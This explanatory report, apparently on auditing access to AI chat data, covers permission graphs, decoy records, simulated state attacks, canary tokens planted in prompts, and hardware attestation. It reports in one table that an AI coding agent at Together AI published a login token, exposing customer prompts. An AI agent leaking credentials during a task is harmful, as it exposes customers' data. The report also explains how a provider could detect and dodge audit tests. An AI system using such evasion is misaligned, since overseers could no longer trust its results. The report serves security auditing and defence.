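Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon systems in July 2025. In September, ProPublica reported, the Pentagon banned the practice for all its cloud suppliers and required them to keep a digital record of foreign engineers' maintenance work. Defense officials had earlier suggested that "view-only" access might be acceptable for engineers from some countries. View-only access would prevent sabotage but not spying, because the engineers could still read the data.

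### TikTok: data stored elsewhere but open to staff in China

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, TikTok's lead privacy regulator in the EU, began an inquiry into transfers of users' data to China on 14 September 2021, according to High Court judge Mulcahy (2025) in *2025 IEHC 619*. TikTok told the inquiry that it stored no European users' data on servers in China. It kept the data in Singapore and the United States, but staff in China could access them remotely. Thousands of employees stood to lose that access, according to PPC Land's *TikTok wins delay on order blocking China data access during appeal*.

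On 2 May 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission (2025) announced that it had fined TikTok €530 million, of which €485 million was for transferring user data to China and €45 million for failing to tell users about the transfers. TikTok's 2021 privacy policy had not named China or explained that staff there could access data stored elsewhere, but the December 2022 version did both. *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes the case as the first enforcement of the transfer rules to concern remote access instead of storage.

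The regulator found that TikTok had failed to verify and demonstrate that the data had protection equivalent to that in the EU, and had not addressed possible access by Chinese authorities. It did not base its decision on evidence that Chinese officials had read anyone's data, so the decision concerns effective access and leaves open whether any state used it.

The inquiry had also relied on a false statement about storage. In February 2025 TikTok discovered that some European data had been on servers in China, and it told the regulator in April. The inquiry had not uncovered this in more than three years. In July 2025 the regulator opened a second inquiry, which included an inspection at TikTok's offices, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*.

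TikTok appealed the first decision, and the Irish courts suspended the order to stop the transfers while the case was heard. In April 2026 RTÉ reported that the Supreme Court had kept that suspension in place. In June the High Court upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law but cancelled the corrective orders. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains that the regulator had wrongly refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law, and had not said why TikTok's newer privacy measures made no difference. The regulator must now reconsider what TikTok has to change. Mulcahy (2026) ruled separately on the fines on 30 June, in *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner*. Stanciuc's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* (2026) reported the same day that TikTok could continue the transfers while the regulator reconsiders.

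The High Court also held that the regulator did not have to study Chinese law itself. A gap in TikTok's own assessment was enough to show a breach. An auditor could apply the same standard to access and refuse to endorse a developer's claim if the developer can't produce a complete account of who can reach its users' chats, even if the auditor has found no misuse.

### Rebuilding the permission graph

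To measure effective access, the auditor builds a permission graph, a map of the links between people, accounts and data. The work runs backwards from the data:

1. List every system that holds readable conversations or the keys to encrypted ones.
2. Take from each system its own record of which accounts can read them.
3. Find everyone who can use those accounts, reset their passwords, change their rights or alter the software that they run.
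4. Repeat step 3 for each newly found person or account until no new names appear.

In the example of 90 people, the auditor might find at step 4 that 15 help-desk workers can reset the password of anyone who edits the reader list. Unless a reset requires a second person or a physical security key, those 15 belong in the count too.

The auditor should take the records from the systems themselves, because an organisation chart or access policy shows only what managers intended. Even the company's central identity system, which manages staff logins, may be incomplete. In 2023 the US cybersecurity agency CISA staged a mock attack on a large federal organisation and found two powerful accounts whose passwords had not changed for more than eight years. Neither was enrolled in the organisation's identity system, so an auditor who relied on its list would have missed both.

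To find this kind of gap, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) advises auditors to compare a company's inventory of AI models with separate records, such as training job logs. An auditor can check access in a similar way, by comparing the list of accounts with the login records. An account that appears in the login records but not on the list shows that the list is incomplete.

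The finished graph describes only one moment. Someone could add themselves to the reader list at 2 a.m., read a dissident's chats and remove themselves by 3 a.m. The auditor also needs the history of permission changes, and should test whether the graph is accurate, for example by having ten employees who are supposed to have no access each try to open a planted test conversation.

### Matching each visit to a reason

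Access logs show who actually opened conversations, if the logs are complete and unaltered. For each entry, the auditor looks for an approved reason, such as a safety flag, a user's request for help or a legal demand. The reason should cover that conversation, that reader and that time. Suppose a log has 5,000 entries for three months, and 4,850 have a matching reason. The other 150 may only reflect poor record-keeping, but if 140 of them come from one engineer, the auditor should find out why.

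This check might have exposed the Twitter case early. An engineer whose job was to keep the site running looked up more than 6,000 accounts in six months, or about 33 a day. The auditor can also compare the accounts staff looked up with the accounts governments have asked about. An engineer who repeatedly looks up the subjects of one country's requests, without working on those requests, may be giving that country's government data the company has refused to hand over.

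An insider can invent a reason for access, for instance by flagging a conversation and then opening it to review the flag. The auditor should check who created each reason, and treat it as weak evidence if that was the person who opened the conversation. A spy among the approved reviewers is much harder to find this way, because they may have a genuine reason for opening every conversation. The log shows that they opened it, but not whether they photographed the screen.

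A technical reviewer needs to check work on the underlying systems by reading a sample of the scripts and working out what they did. A former Microsoft engineer told ProPublica that escorts would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. A clerk comparing the log with the maintenance request would also miss it, because the two would match.

The company also has to keep logs long enough to investigate an intrusion that goes unnoticed for months. The organisation that CISA tested kept some of its logs for only 60 to 90 days. If an intruder has been inside for five months, 90-day logs no longer cover roughly the first two months. Longer retention helps investigators, but it also leaves more staff data for an intruder to steal, so the company should set a limit and include it in its retention claim.

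### Suppliers and remote staff

For each supplier, the auditor should establish which people can access the data, who employs them and where they are when they access it. The contract may cover only part of this. Microsoft's escorts often worked for staffing companies, a fact missing from the security plan ProPublica obtained. An AI developer that uses outside reviewers should be able to name every company in the chain, including the subcontractor that employs the reviewers.

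The auditor can compare those answers with connection records, which show where logins appear to come from. The records are only a partial check, because a remote worker or an intruder can connect through another country. They also miss people who never log in. Microsoft's engineers in China met their escorts by video call, so the login to the Pentagon's system was American. To find such people, the auditor has to interview the staff who do the work and review the calls and support requests behind a sample of their sessions.

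Links between organisations need the same attention. CISA's team moved from the organisation it was testing into a partner organisation's network. CISA notes that ordinary audits rarely examine such routes, because different owners control the networks, legal agreements restrict testing and suppliers reveal little. A developer's cloud host and resellers pose the same problem. If the auditor can't get permission to examine them, the auditor should state in the audit opinion that they are excluded.

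### Decoy records

A decoy record is a fake conversation or personnel file that nobody has a reason to open. Opening it sets off an alarm. The alarm should go to people outside the group being watched, since an engineer who runs the alarm system could switch it off before opening a decoy. Decoys test access inside the company, whereas an outside auditor can detect when someone uses a canary token placed in a prompt.

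Decoys work best against people who browse or copy in bulk. Suppose a service has 2,000 accounts that a state would probably want, belonging to diplomats, journalists and exiles, and the auditor adds 100 convincing decoys. An intruder who opens 40 of the 2,100 at random has about an 86% chance of opening at least one decoy. But an intruder who already has the names of 40 real people and opens only their accounts won't open any decoys.

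Spies often know their targets' names, as the Twitter case suggests, so auditors could monitor real accounts as well as decoys. A journalist who fears surveillance could agree to let the auditor receive an alert whenever an employee opens their records. This alert is weaker evidence of misuse than one from a decoy, because the employee may have a good reason to open the records, but the auditor can ask for that reason the same day.

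### Staff data

Staff records need the same four steps, but more of the risk comes from permitted access. Personnel teams read files as part of their job, security investigators may open messages and device logs, and IT administrators can often reset any password or open any mailbox. Suppose 15 personnel staff, 10 investigators, 25 administrators and 12 employees of the payroll company can each open an engineer's file. All 62 may have permission, so an auditor who looked only for rule-breaking would find nothing wrong.

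The auditor should therefore ask which parts of the file each group needs. Payroll staff need bank details but not interview notes, and a manager approving leave doesn't need the names of the employee's relatives abroad. If the company stores these parts separately, one stolen login exposes less of what a state could use to pressure someone.

Matching visits to reasons is also harder, because a personnel officer can give a plausible reason for opening almost any file. The auditor can compare visits with dated events, such as a hiring decision, a pay change or a complaint. An officer who opens the files of 30 chip engineers in a week with no such events should have to explain why. As a decoy, the company can create a fictitious employee with an attractive job title, though it has to keep the entry out of payroll and tax reports.

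Someone outside the security team needs to review its investigators' access, because the investigators may control the logs that record it. Investigators' messages are also valuable to an intruder. In CISA's exercise, staff discussed active investigations through accounts on the network that the testers had already taken over. A real intruder could have used those discussions to learn which parts of its operation the defenders had found.

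### Attacks that copy a named state group

The audit steps so far examine the company's controls one at a time. In a simulated attack, a red team tries to get past all of them together. The Bank of England introduced CBEST in 2014 to test British financial firms this way, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. In both, specialists use intelligence about real attackers to identify the groups likely to target a firm, which may include a named state group, and describe how they have behaved. The red team then imitates those groups against the firm's live systems. Only a small group inside the firm knows about the test, so the defenders respond as they would to a real intrusion. Under current TIBER-EU rules, the active attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the red team and defenders review it together afterwards.

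For an AI developer, the target could be a planted conversation and a planted personnel file. Testers could retrieve these to prove that they had reached the data, and would not need to read anyone's real chats. Such a test can imitate only behaviour that someone has already detected and described, so even an accurate imitation of a known group may leave out its best methods.

In some exercises, the company gives testers an ordinary employee's laptop and login, or a conversation reviewer's access rights, and they see how much further they can get. The testers assume that a state has already recruited or hacked that employee, and measure the damage it could do. For Twitter, the useful starting point would have been the account of an engineer who kept the site running.

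### SILENTSHIELD

CISA's 2023 exercise, SILENTSHIELD, lasted about eight months. For the first five, the agency's team imitated a state attacker without warning the organisation's defenders. The team took full control of the main office network, reached some of the most sensitive servers and crossed into a partner organisation. After meeting its first objectives, it switched to a wider and often less sophisticated set of tools to attract attention. It also left the system logs intact.

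The defenders never recognised the operation as a whole, and they did not appear to be actively investigating when CISA told them about it in the fifth month. They had fragments of the evidence. Security software had blocked several of the team's tools, but staff did not always review its alerts. System administrators had spent weeks investigating odd network behaviour without the security team knowing. One afternoon, a fault in one of the testers' tools sent out 8 gigabytes of traffic, enough for about 270,000 ten-page chats, and the organisation's monitoring did not flag it as unusual.

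The exercise shows that a large organisation with monitoring software, logs and a forensics team can miss a five-month intrusion. An auditor who had checked only that those defences existed would have learned little about whether they worked. Because the exercise covered a single organisation, it can't give a detection rate for federal agencies, let alone for AI developers, whose security may be much better.

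CISA can legally look for weaknesses in a federal agency's systems without that agency's permission. An auditor normally needs a private developer's consent to test its systems, and the developer can set limits. For example, it might exclude its cloud host or rule out testing during the week of a product launch. The auditor's report should state these limits, because an attacker will not follow them.

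### What a failed attack shows

If testers reach the planted conversation, a state with more resources could presumably reach it too. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that a state would fail, because the testers are less capable than the attackers the company fears.

Five testers working for 12 weeks put in 60 person-weeks. An OC4 operation on RAND's scale, with 100 specialists for a year, puts in 5,200, or about 87 times as many. An OC5 operation, with 1,000 specialists for three years, would put in 156,000, or 2,600 times as many. Testers also can't threaten an engineer's parents, bribe a reviewer, break into a supplier that hasn't agreed to the test or serve a secret order. If they fail by lawful means, the result doesn't show whether those methods would work.

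The reason the testers failed also matters. If the defenders noticed them and shut them out, that is good evidence the defenders can detect those methods. If the testers simply ran out of time, a state could have carried on. If they found a promising route through a supplier but had no permission to use it, the auditor should report an open weakness, even though the attack formally failed. The auditor therefore needs the testers' full record, including every route they abandoned.

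Simulated attacks that begin outside the company are close to useless for testing defenses against states at the OC5 level. Exercises that begin inside are more informative, because the company can give the testers access that the law stops them from taking. An auditor can't bribe a reviewer, but the company can hand over a reviewer's account. It can also give the testers control of one server, on the assumption that a state has found an unknown flaw in it. If the testers still can't reach other users' conversations, the auditor learns something about how far a state could get with one recruit or one flaw.

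A failed test attack shows only that the testers' methods did not work from that starting point in the time they had. A state might have recruits in two teams, such as one who runs the backups and another who holds the keys. The company can test that combination too, but it can't test every combination. The auditor could properly report, for example: "Starting with one reviewer's account, five testers had 12 weeks and did not open any conversation outside that reviewer's cases. The defenders detected them on day nine."

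## Planting traceable secrets to test a provider from outside

Permission reviews and simulated attacks both need the developer's cooperation. An outsider acting as an ordinary customer can test some of the same claims without the developer's cooperation or knowledge, by sending the service a canary token (a secret that exists nowhere else) and waiting to see whether anyone uses it.

### How the test works

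1. The tester makes a secret that nobody could guess, such as a web link ending in a long random string or a working key to an empty cloud account.
2. The tester sends it once, in one prompt, by one route, and records the time, the model, the route and the privacy setting.
3. The tester controls the system that would receive any use of the secret, such as the web server behind the link, and logs every attempt.
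4. When someone uses the secret, the tester looks it up in the record and finds the one prompt that contained it.

Nobody will guess such a secret by luck. If a tester planted two million strings of 128 random bits, someone making a billion guesses a second for a year would have about 2 chances in 10 quadrillion of finding any of them. A leak from the tester's list is a more realistic worry. The tester can check for this by including some secrets on the list that it never sends to the provider. If someone uses one of those, the list has leaked.

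A triggered secret points to the route it was sent by, which may include several companies. Many customers buy AI through a router, a company that passes each request on to one of many providers. As HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, put it, "every hop can see the entire prompt and response" (quoted in *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026)). To find out which company leaked a secret, the tester sends different secrets by overlapping routes.

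| Route | Secrets sent | Secrets used |
|---|---|---|
| Router A to host P | 200 | 31 |
| Router B to host P | 200 | 28 |
| Directly to host P | 200 | 30 |
| Router A to host Q | 200 | 0 |

Host P is the only company on all three leaking routes, so the leak is probably at P or at another company that P forwards prompts to.

### What Dragos found

On 19 November, Moore (2026) reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that Dragos had used this method, sending nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. The secrets in them included web links, server names, passwords and keys to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud. The keys worked, but they opened empty accounts that logged all activity.

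The team also mapped where the prompts went. Each request included a link to an image on Dragos's server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address and the time. Some requests contained small deliberate errors, and each router wrapped the next company's error message in its own, which exposed the chain of companies. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) reports that the team traced about 2,000 routes and that several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

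Intruders were stealing data from at least three hosting providers, companies that run AI models on their machines for others to use. The earliest theft dated from mid-July, and none of the three providers knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest case. During a few short windows in late October, Dragos sent one provider a couple of hundred AWS keys, each in a single request, and the intruder took every request. The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, so Dragos inferred that the intruder was copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems.

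In some cases, the thief tested the keys within hours, then searched the accounts for more secrets and tried to create new users to keep access. At the other two breached providers, some of the stolen requests were flagged for zero data retention (ZDR). Someone used secrets from two of the providers on the same rented server, so one intruder had apparently broken into both. The providers were also handling real customers' requests, which Dragos thinks the thieves almost certainly copied too, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026).

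Other people read prompts without breaking in. One marketplace sends each customer's request to the seller with the lowest price for the model. Some sellers set low prices, switched on request logging and read the requests. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand to try to log in to Dragos's test servers. The same person tried several planted AWS keys, including one that Dragos had sent through a different router. That router's operator had been forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers, and has since told Dragos that it stopped.

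Between July and October, a Chinese AI lab's systems opened the planted links in over half of the prompts that Dragos sent to the lab's models. They opened the links in about two thirds of the prompts flagged against data collection or retention. They also opened links from prompts that Dragos had sent to US companies reselling the lab's models. Twenty-four days after one prompt, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, the link had been opened on three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai.

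### How the companies responded

OpenRouter, a large router, acted three days after Dragos published. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the company removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. An endpoint is a provider's connection for a particular model. OpenRouter also notified customers who might be affected and is adapting the Dragos method for continuous use. Neither company has named its three providers, so they may not be the same three.

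OpenRouter said the findings "did not show any breach or unauthorized access of OpenRouter", which is a weaker statement than that no breach occurred. The pattern of thefts is some evidence that OpenRouter was not breached, because Dragos traced the thefts to particular providers, whereas an intruder copying everything at the router would have collected secrets sent to every provider.

Dragos's post did not name the Chinese lab, but Dragos has since identified it as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which cites Reuters. In a notice on 24 November, summarised in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax said that a security monitor had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including ZDR requests, stored them in a log and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax said it had recorded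 only links and internet addresses, and had found no sign that prompts or replies had reached third parties. It switched off the monitor on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. The deletion protects customers, but an auditor can no longer examine those entries to check what the monitor had kept.

Two companies that resell MiniMax's models gave their customers stronger warnings. Atlas Cloud told users of three of the models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed. StreamLake blamed a configuration error and warned that third parties might have read or kept content sent to two MiniMax endpoints before 22 October.

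Three other providers published incident reports, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, summarises.

| Provider | What went wrong | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published a login token for a private store of prompt samples, and an outsider downloaded the samples and searched them for credentials | Requests to three models, mainly on four days in June and July |
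| Phala | An intruder took over a server that was running without all its usual protections, and could read requests during processing | Requests to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November |
| Novita | A routing fault sent more requests to MiniMax's own service than Novita had intended | Some requests to MiniMax models, with no dates given |

*Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the downloaded samples included five decoy credentials security researchers had planted. Together had collected the samples for software testing and kept them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. An auditor who searched only the machines that run Together's models would have missed this copy, but a planted secret could reveal it even if no one knew where to look. Together has since made ZDR the default for new accounts.

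### What a triggered secret proves

The way someone uses a secret affects which claim it can refute.

| What the tester sees | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A server fetches the link seconds after the prompt | Software on the route read the link | Whether anyone stored the prompt |
| Someone fetches the link weeks later | Someone kept at least the link | Who kept it, and whether they kept the rest |
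| Several phones and computers open the link within minutes | People probably saw the link | Whether they read the prompt |
| A stranger tries a planted key | Someone took or misused the key | Where they got it, and whether the provider had stored it |

A single fetch of a link while a server processes the prompt doesn't prove retention. The server may need the page or image to answer, and Dragos relied on such fetches to trace its routes. A security scanner may also open a link to check for danger, then discard it. Automatically fetching a private link can still cause harm, for example if it opens a confidential file, but that is a different failure from keeping the prompt.

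A later fetch is better evidence of storage, but how much it proves depends on what the provider promised. Twenty-four days is far too long under ZDR but within the 30 days for which OpenAI normally keeps API logs. To test a 30-day retention claim, the tester has to watch for uses after day 30. The Hacker News reports that a large US provider was still fetching a planted link more than two months after a single request to its search endpoint. The provider had evidently kept the link, but a search service may collect web addresses as part of its normal operation, so the tester would have to check whether the service's terms allowed that.

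The link posted on Feishu is strong evidence of storage because Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters when reporting the problem, so whoever posted the full link must have had another source. Dragos concluded that this source was a stored copy of the full prompt. If the lab was MiniMax, an employee could instead have found the complete link in the security log without seeing the rest of the prompt. Even then, the company would have kept part of what the customer sent.

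A tester could separate these possibilities by planting two secrets in each prompt, a link and a password that looks nothing like a link. A log of links would contain only the link. If someone later tried the password as well, the company or an intruder must have kept more of the text.

A stolen key doesn't prove that the provider stored the prompt either. The late-October intruder could copy requests as they arrived, and Phala's intruder could read them during processing. Moore commented that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". Both providers could have kept a ZDR promise even though an access-control claim that covered outsiders would have been false.

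The tester also has to establish which company made the promise. If a customer sends Novita a prompt under zero data retention (ZDR) and a routing fault passes it to MiniMax, Novita may have broken its promise even if MiniMax followed its own terms.

### A state that reads and does nothing

A thief who steals a cloud key usually wants to use it, but an intelligence service reading a diplomat's chats can get the information it wants without using a planted key or opening a planted link. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* that canaries which rely on a network connection fail when the thief works offline or anonymously, or when software strips out the part that makes the connection.

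If a thief has k planted secrets and independently uses each with probability u, the chance that at least one triggers is 1 − (1 − u)ᵏ. A criminal who has stolen ten and tries half of the keys they find (u = 0.5) has a 99.9% chance of triggering at least one. A spy who uses one in 1,000 has a 1% chance with ten secrets and an 18% chance with 200. An intelligence service that forbids its analysts to use anything they find in stolen data has a u of zero, so planted secrets would never reveal it. If nobody uses a secret during the test, most of an auditor's suspicion of a state therefore remains.

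Like decoy records, planted secrets also won't help if the state copies only the chats of people it has already chosen.

The thieves Dragos caught behaved much more like criminals than patient spies. They tried keys quickly and attempted to switch on AI models in other people's cloud accounts. One used ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for testing whether systems can be broken into. Cornelißen notes that ARTEX had also appeared in an espionage case known as Vapor Panda, but this is weak evidence that a state was involved, because different groups can use the same tool.

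Raz and colleagues propose a canary that works even if the thief never contacts the tester. They hide an identifier in a document's text, and participating AI companies scan uploads for it. If a spy asked one of these companies' models to summarise stolen chats, the scan would find the identifier. In tests, Raz and colleagues recovered every identifier after ordinary copying and cleaning of the text. When they encoded the identifier in both invisible character changes and word choice, they still recovered 97% after deliberate attempts to remove it. A state could avoid the scan by running an open-weight model on its own machines, so the method would catch only spies who used a participating company.

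### A provider that recognises the test

A dishonest provider could pass the test by treating the tester's prompts differently. Volkswagen similarly cheated on diesel emissions tests, using software that recognised an official test and cut pollution only then. A provider might notice a new account that sends thousands of prompts from a security company's network, each containing one link and one key. It could then delete those prompts at once and keep everyone else's. An intruder could also learn to spot such signs, and might avoid any key that opens an empty account.

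Tests become easier to recognise once they are routine. OpenRouter's continuous checks should catch careless providers, but a provider that wants to cheat will expect the checks. To keep them hard to recognise, OpenRouter would have to keep changing the accounts, the wording and the types of secret.

A provider can also remove the signal without fixing the problem. MiniMax has switched off the monitor that opened links on the routes it confirmed. Repeating Dragos's test there using only links would probably give a clean result whether or not the company still stored customers' prompts. Nothing suggests that MiniMax intended this, but an auditor checking the repair would need a different kind of secret or access to the company's internal systems.

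A test is best hidden in real customer traffic. Dragos recommends that customers put canary credentials in their own requests and treat any use as an incident. If 2,000 businesses each planted five secrets a month in their normal work, a provider trying to evade the test would have to find 10,000 secrets a month among prompts from long-standing customers. An auditor could collect the results without opening an account. The businesses would have to plant the secrets in the data that matter to them, since a secret in public marketing text provides little evidence about who reads their legal files.

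### Better bait and longer waits

Bait meant for a state has to offer something the state wants and can get only by acting. An intelligence service has little use for an empty cloud account, but it might write to a private email address that appears only in an invented exile's chats. Any message to that address would show that someone had read the chats. The exile would need a believable account, with months of ordinary questions in the right language and at plausible hours.

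The tester should spread the secrets over time, because the largest theft that Dragos found happened in short windows. Suppose an intruder copies everything for two hours on the 20th of the month. A tester who sends 720 prompts on the 1st will miss the theft, while one who sends a prompt every hour for 30 days will have about two in the stolen batch. The tester also has to keep watching afterwards, because Dragos would have missed the link on Feishu in a test that ended after a week.

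Long observation conflicts with the duty to warn people. Once a secret triggers, real customers may be losing data too, and each week the tester waits could expose more of them. Dragos's partial disclosure is a useful compromise because the tester can give the provider enough of the secret to find the affected request and still recognise any later use of the full secret.

An exile invented as bait must not resemble a real person, because a state that believed the story might arrest someone who fits the description. A planted key must open only an isolated account, so a thief can't use it to attack anyone else. The tester should log what visitors do on the tester's own systems but not enter the visitors' systems. In the EU, visitors' IP addresses can count as personal data, so the tester needs a lawful reason to collect them and a date for deleting them.

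False accounts may break a provider's terms of service. The US Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, but the provider could still sue or close the accounts. An auditor can reduce that risk by getting written consent from a few senior people at the provider, who don't tell the staff running the service which accounts belong to the test. The auditor then depends on those few people to keep the test secret.

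### From hosting companies to leading developers

Breaches at three hosting companies can't be used to estimate a failure rate for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A customer who buys directly from a leading developer avoids the router, the reseller and the marketplace seller, which caused much of the trouble in the Dragos study. The developer probably also has a larger security team than a small hosting company. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, Dragos considers buying directly the least exposed option other than running a model on one's own machines, although a breach or a data-sharing agreement could still leak the data.

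Some of these findings also apply to leading developers. None of the three breached providers knew about the theft, and a leading developer might not know about one either. Any developer can also have a forgotten store of test samples like Together's, or a security tool that opens customers' links. MiniMax develops its own models, so the problem with its monitor isn't limited to resellers. A customer who reaches a leading developer's model through another company also faces the risks of extra hops.

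An auditor with access to a leading developer's systems can learn more from a planted secret than Dragos could from outside. When a secret triggers, the auditor can look up the conversation that contained it in the access log. If the log shows that an approved reviewer opened the conversation an hour earlier, the auditor knows whom to question. If it shows no visit, either the log is incomplete or someone copied the conversation by a route the log doesn't cover.

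## What hardware attestation proves and where it stops

A planted secret can expose a leak only after the provider has received the prompt. Hardware attestation, a chip's signed statement about which software it is running, lets a customer check that software before sending anything. A contract does not give the customer this check. For example, *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) cites a disclosure by the software company Notion that its supplier Fireworks AI had kept data despite a contractual promise of zero data retention (ZDR).

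The signed statement protects data only if the chip also keeps that data from everyone else on the machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor meant to do this, even against the machine's operator. It encrypts the memory it uses and disables debugging tools, so the server's own operating system can't read the data inside. The industry calls the combination of a signed statement and a TEE confidential computing.

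### From start-up to the first encrypted prompt

ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), by France's cybersecurity agency, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), which Anthropic wrote with a security company, describe much the same process:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the server starts the TEE, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads. Engineers call this hash the measurement.
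3. The software in the TEE creates a pair of encryption keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key stays in the TEE.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the processor model, the firmware version and the public key. The report also includes an expiry time or a random number from the user's device, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
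5. The user's device checks the signature, the certificate, the firmware version and the report's freshness, then looks for the measurement on a public list of approved software.
6. If every check succeeds, the device encrypts the prompt with the public key and sends it.

If an administrator adds one line to the program so that it copies each prompt to a disk, the measurement changes completely. The device can't find the new measurement on the list, so it doesn't send the prompt. Because every device runs this check itself, the check covers even a single diplomat whom a provider treats differently, and whom an auditor sampling 300 accounts would probably miss.

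Large models run mainly on GPUs, so the protected area has to include them. Some GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own TEE and can exchange encrypted data with the processor. Engineers can also attach an ordinary GPU to the processor's TEE, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight", because the data travel to the GPU unencrypted.

### Linking the fingerprint to code that people can read

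A measurement is a hash, so an auditor cannot learn from it what the program does. The auditor needs the source code and evidence that the running program was built from it. But two people who build a program from the same code usually get slightly different files, and therefore different hashes, for instance because each file includes the time it was built.

A reproducible build produces the same binary each time from the same source code. An auditor can therefore read the code, build it on a separate computer and compare the binary's hash with the one the chip signed. If they match, the chip loaded the code that the auditor read. Without this check, a company could publish harmless code and run a program with an extra line in it. A state that had broken into the company's build computer could add the same line without the company knowing.

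A public log adds a record of approved software versions over time. Devices refuse any software missing from the log, so a company can't give one dissident a special version without publishing its fingerprint where others may notice it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that stored attestations and code changes also let an auditor check later what ran on a given day. The log shows that the code was available to read, but not that anyone has read it.

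Some of the code is usually closed source. *Security Model*, by the AI developer Cohere, says that customers don't have to trust Cohere or the cloud provider, but notes that some low-level firmware is not open source.

### Designs in use and in testing

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for requests too demanding for the model on a user's phone. The system runs on Apple's own chips, and Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* presents it as an extension of the phone's security into the cloud. Willison (2024) quotes the company's promise to publish the software image of every production build and list each one in a tamper-evident log. Apple's devices send data only to servers that attest to running software listed in that log.

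Apple also tries to prevent attackers from steering a particular person's requests to a server the attackers control. Suppose an intruder controls one of 10,000 servers, and the system assigns requests at random. A target who sends 100 requests in a month has about a 1% chance of reaching the compromised server. If the intruder could choose the server, the chance would be 100%.

Meta's Private Processing handles WhatsApp features such as message summaries. It runs on processors and GPUs from AMD and Nvidia, so its users rely on those companies' signing keys, whereas Apple's users rely on Apple for the chip, the server and the phone.

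Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs describes a design, which Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents as research. The design aims to protect the model's weights and user data, and a company can pursue either aim alone. In one version, the provider's ordinary servers decrypt the prompt and forward it to the TEE, while in the other, the prompt stays encrypted until it is inside the TEE. A company that chose the first version could correctly say that its model runs in a TEE, even though its front-end servers could read every prompt. An auditor therefore has to ask where prompts are decrypted.

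OpenAI introduced its Private Inference service in September 2026. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman announced on 25 November that a small group of business customers was testing it. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that the service is an alpha version with no published price. Other OpenAI customers still depend on the company's policies and internal controls.

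In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that works on this infrastructure, lists incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Every update changes the measurement. If engineers discover a serious flaw, users are safer if it is fixed the same day, but outside auditors may need weeks to read the new version.

### What a valid attestation supports

When every check succeeds, the user has good evidence only that a genuine chip of this model, with this firmware version, loaded software with this fingerprint, and that the software's TEE created this public key. Even this evidence depends on the signature algorithm being secure. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether the cryptographic weaknesses they announced on 5 December affect any algorithm that chip makers use.

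Users care about a broader claim, that nobody else can read the prompt and nobody keeps it. To get from the narrow statement to the broad one, they have to assume that:

- the approved software doesn't store or leak prompts
- the hardware keeps out people who control or can touch the machine
- the prompt goes to the same machine that produced the report
- the manufacturer certifies only genuine chips, and nobody else has its keys
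- everything worth protecting is inside the TEE.

Researchers or intruders have broken most of these assumptions in practice.

### Approved software with a flaw: NEAR AI

NEAR AI sells access to open models that run inside TEEs. In November 2026 an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that runs the models, and could then run code on one of the company's servers. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) states that on 8 November the intruder could have seen requests, including confidential ones, as that server processed them. The company found no sign that the intruder had reached stored conversations or uploaded files from its Private Chat service.

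The TEE worked as designed. A chip measures software when it loads, so the chip's report normally stays the same if someone later exploits a flaw to take over that software. A customer who checked the attestation during the intrusion could have received a valid one.

The intrusion depended on two mistakes by NEAR AI as well as the flaw in SGLang. According to Miller, the company had left some of SGLang's control functions without a password, and a fault in its proxy, the program that screens incoming requests, let an outsider reach them. The app maker teemoon had voluntarily reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July. Its reviewers noted the missing password in August, and in September they noted that only the proxy kept outsiders from reaching the functions. They did not notice the fault in the proxy or that one of the functions could run code.

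NEAR AI fixed SGLang on all its servers, replaced credentials and reported the flaw to the SGLang project. It said it would now examine the software in the TEE as rigorously as the TEE itself.

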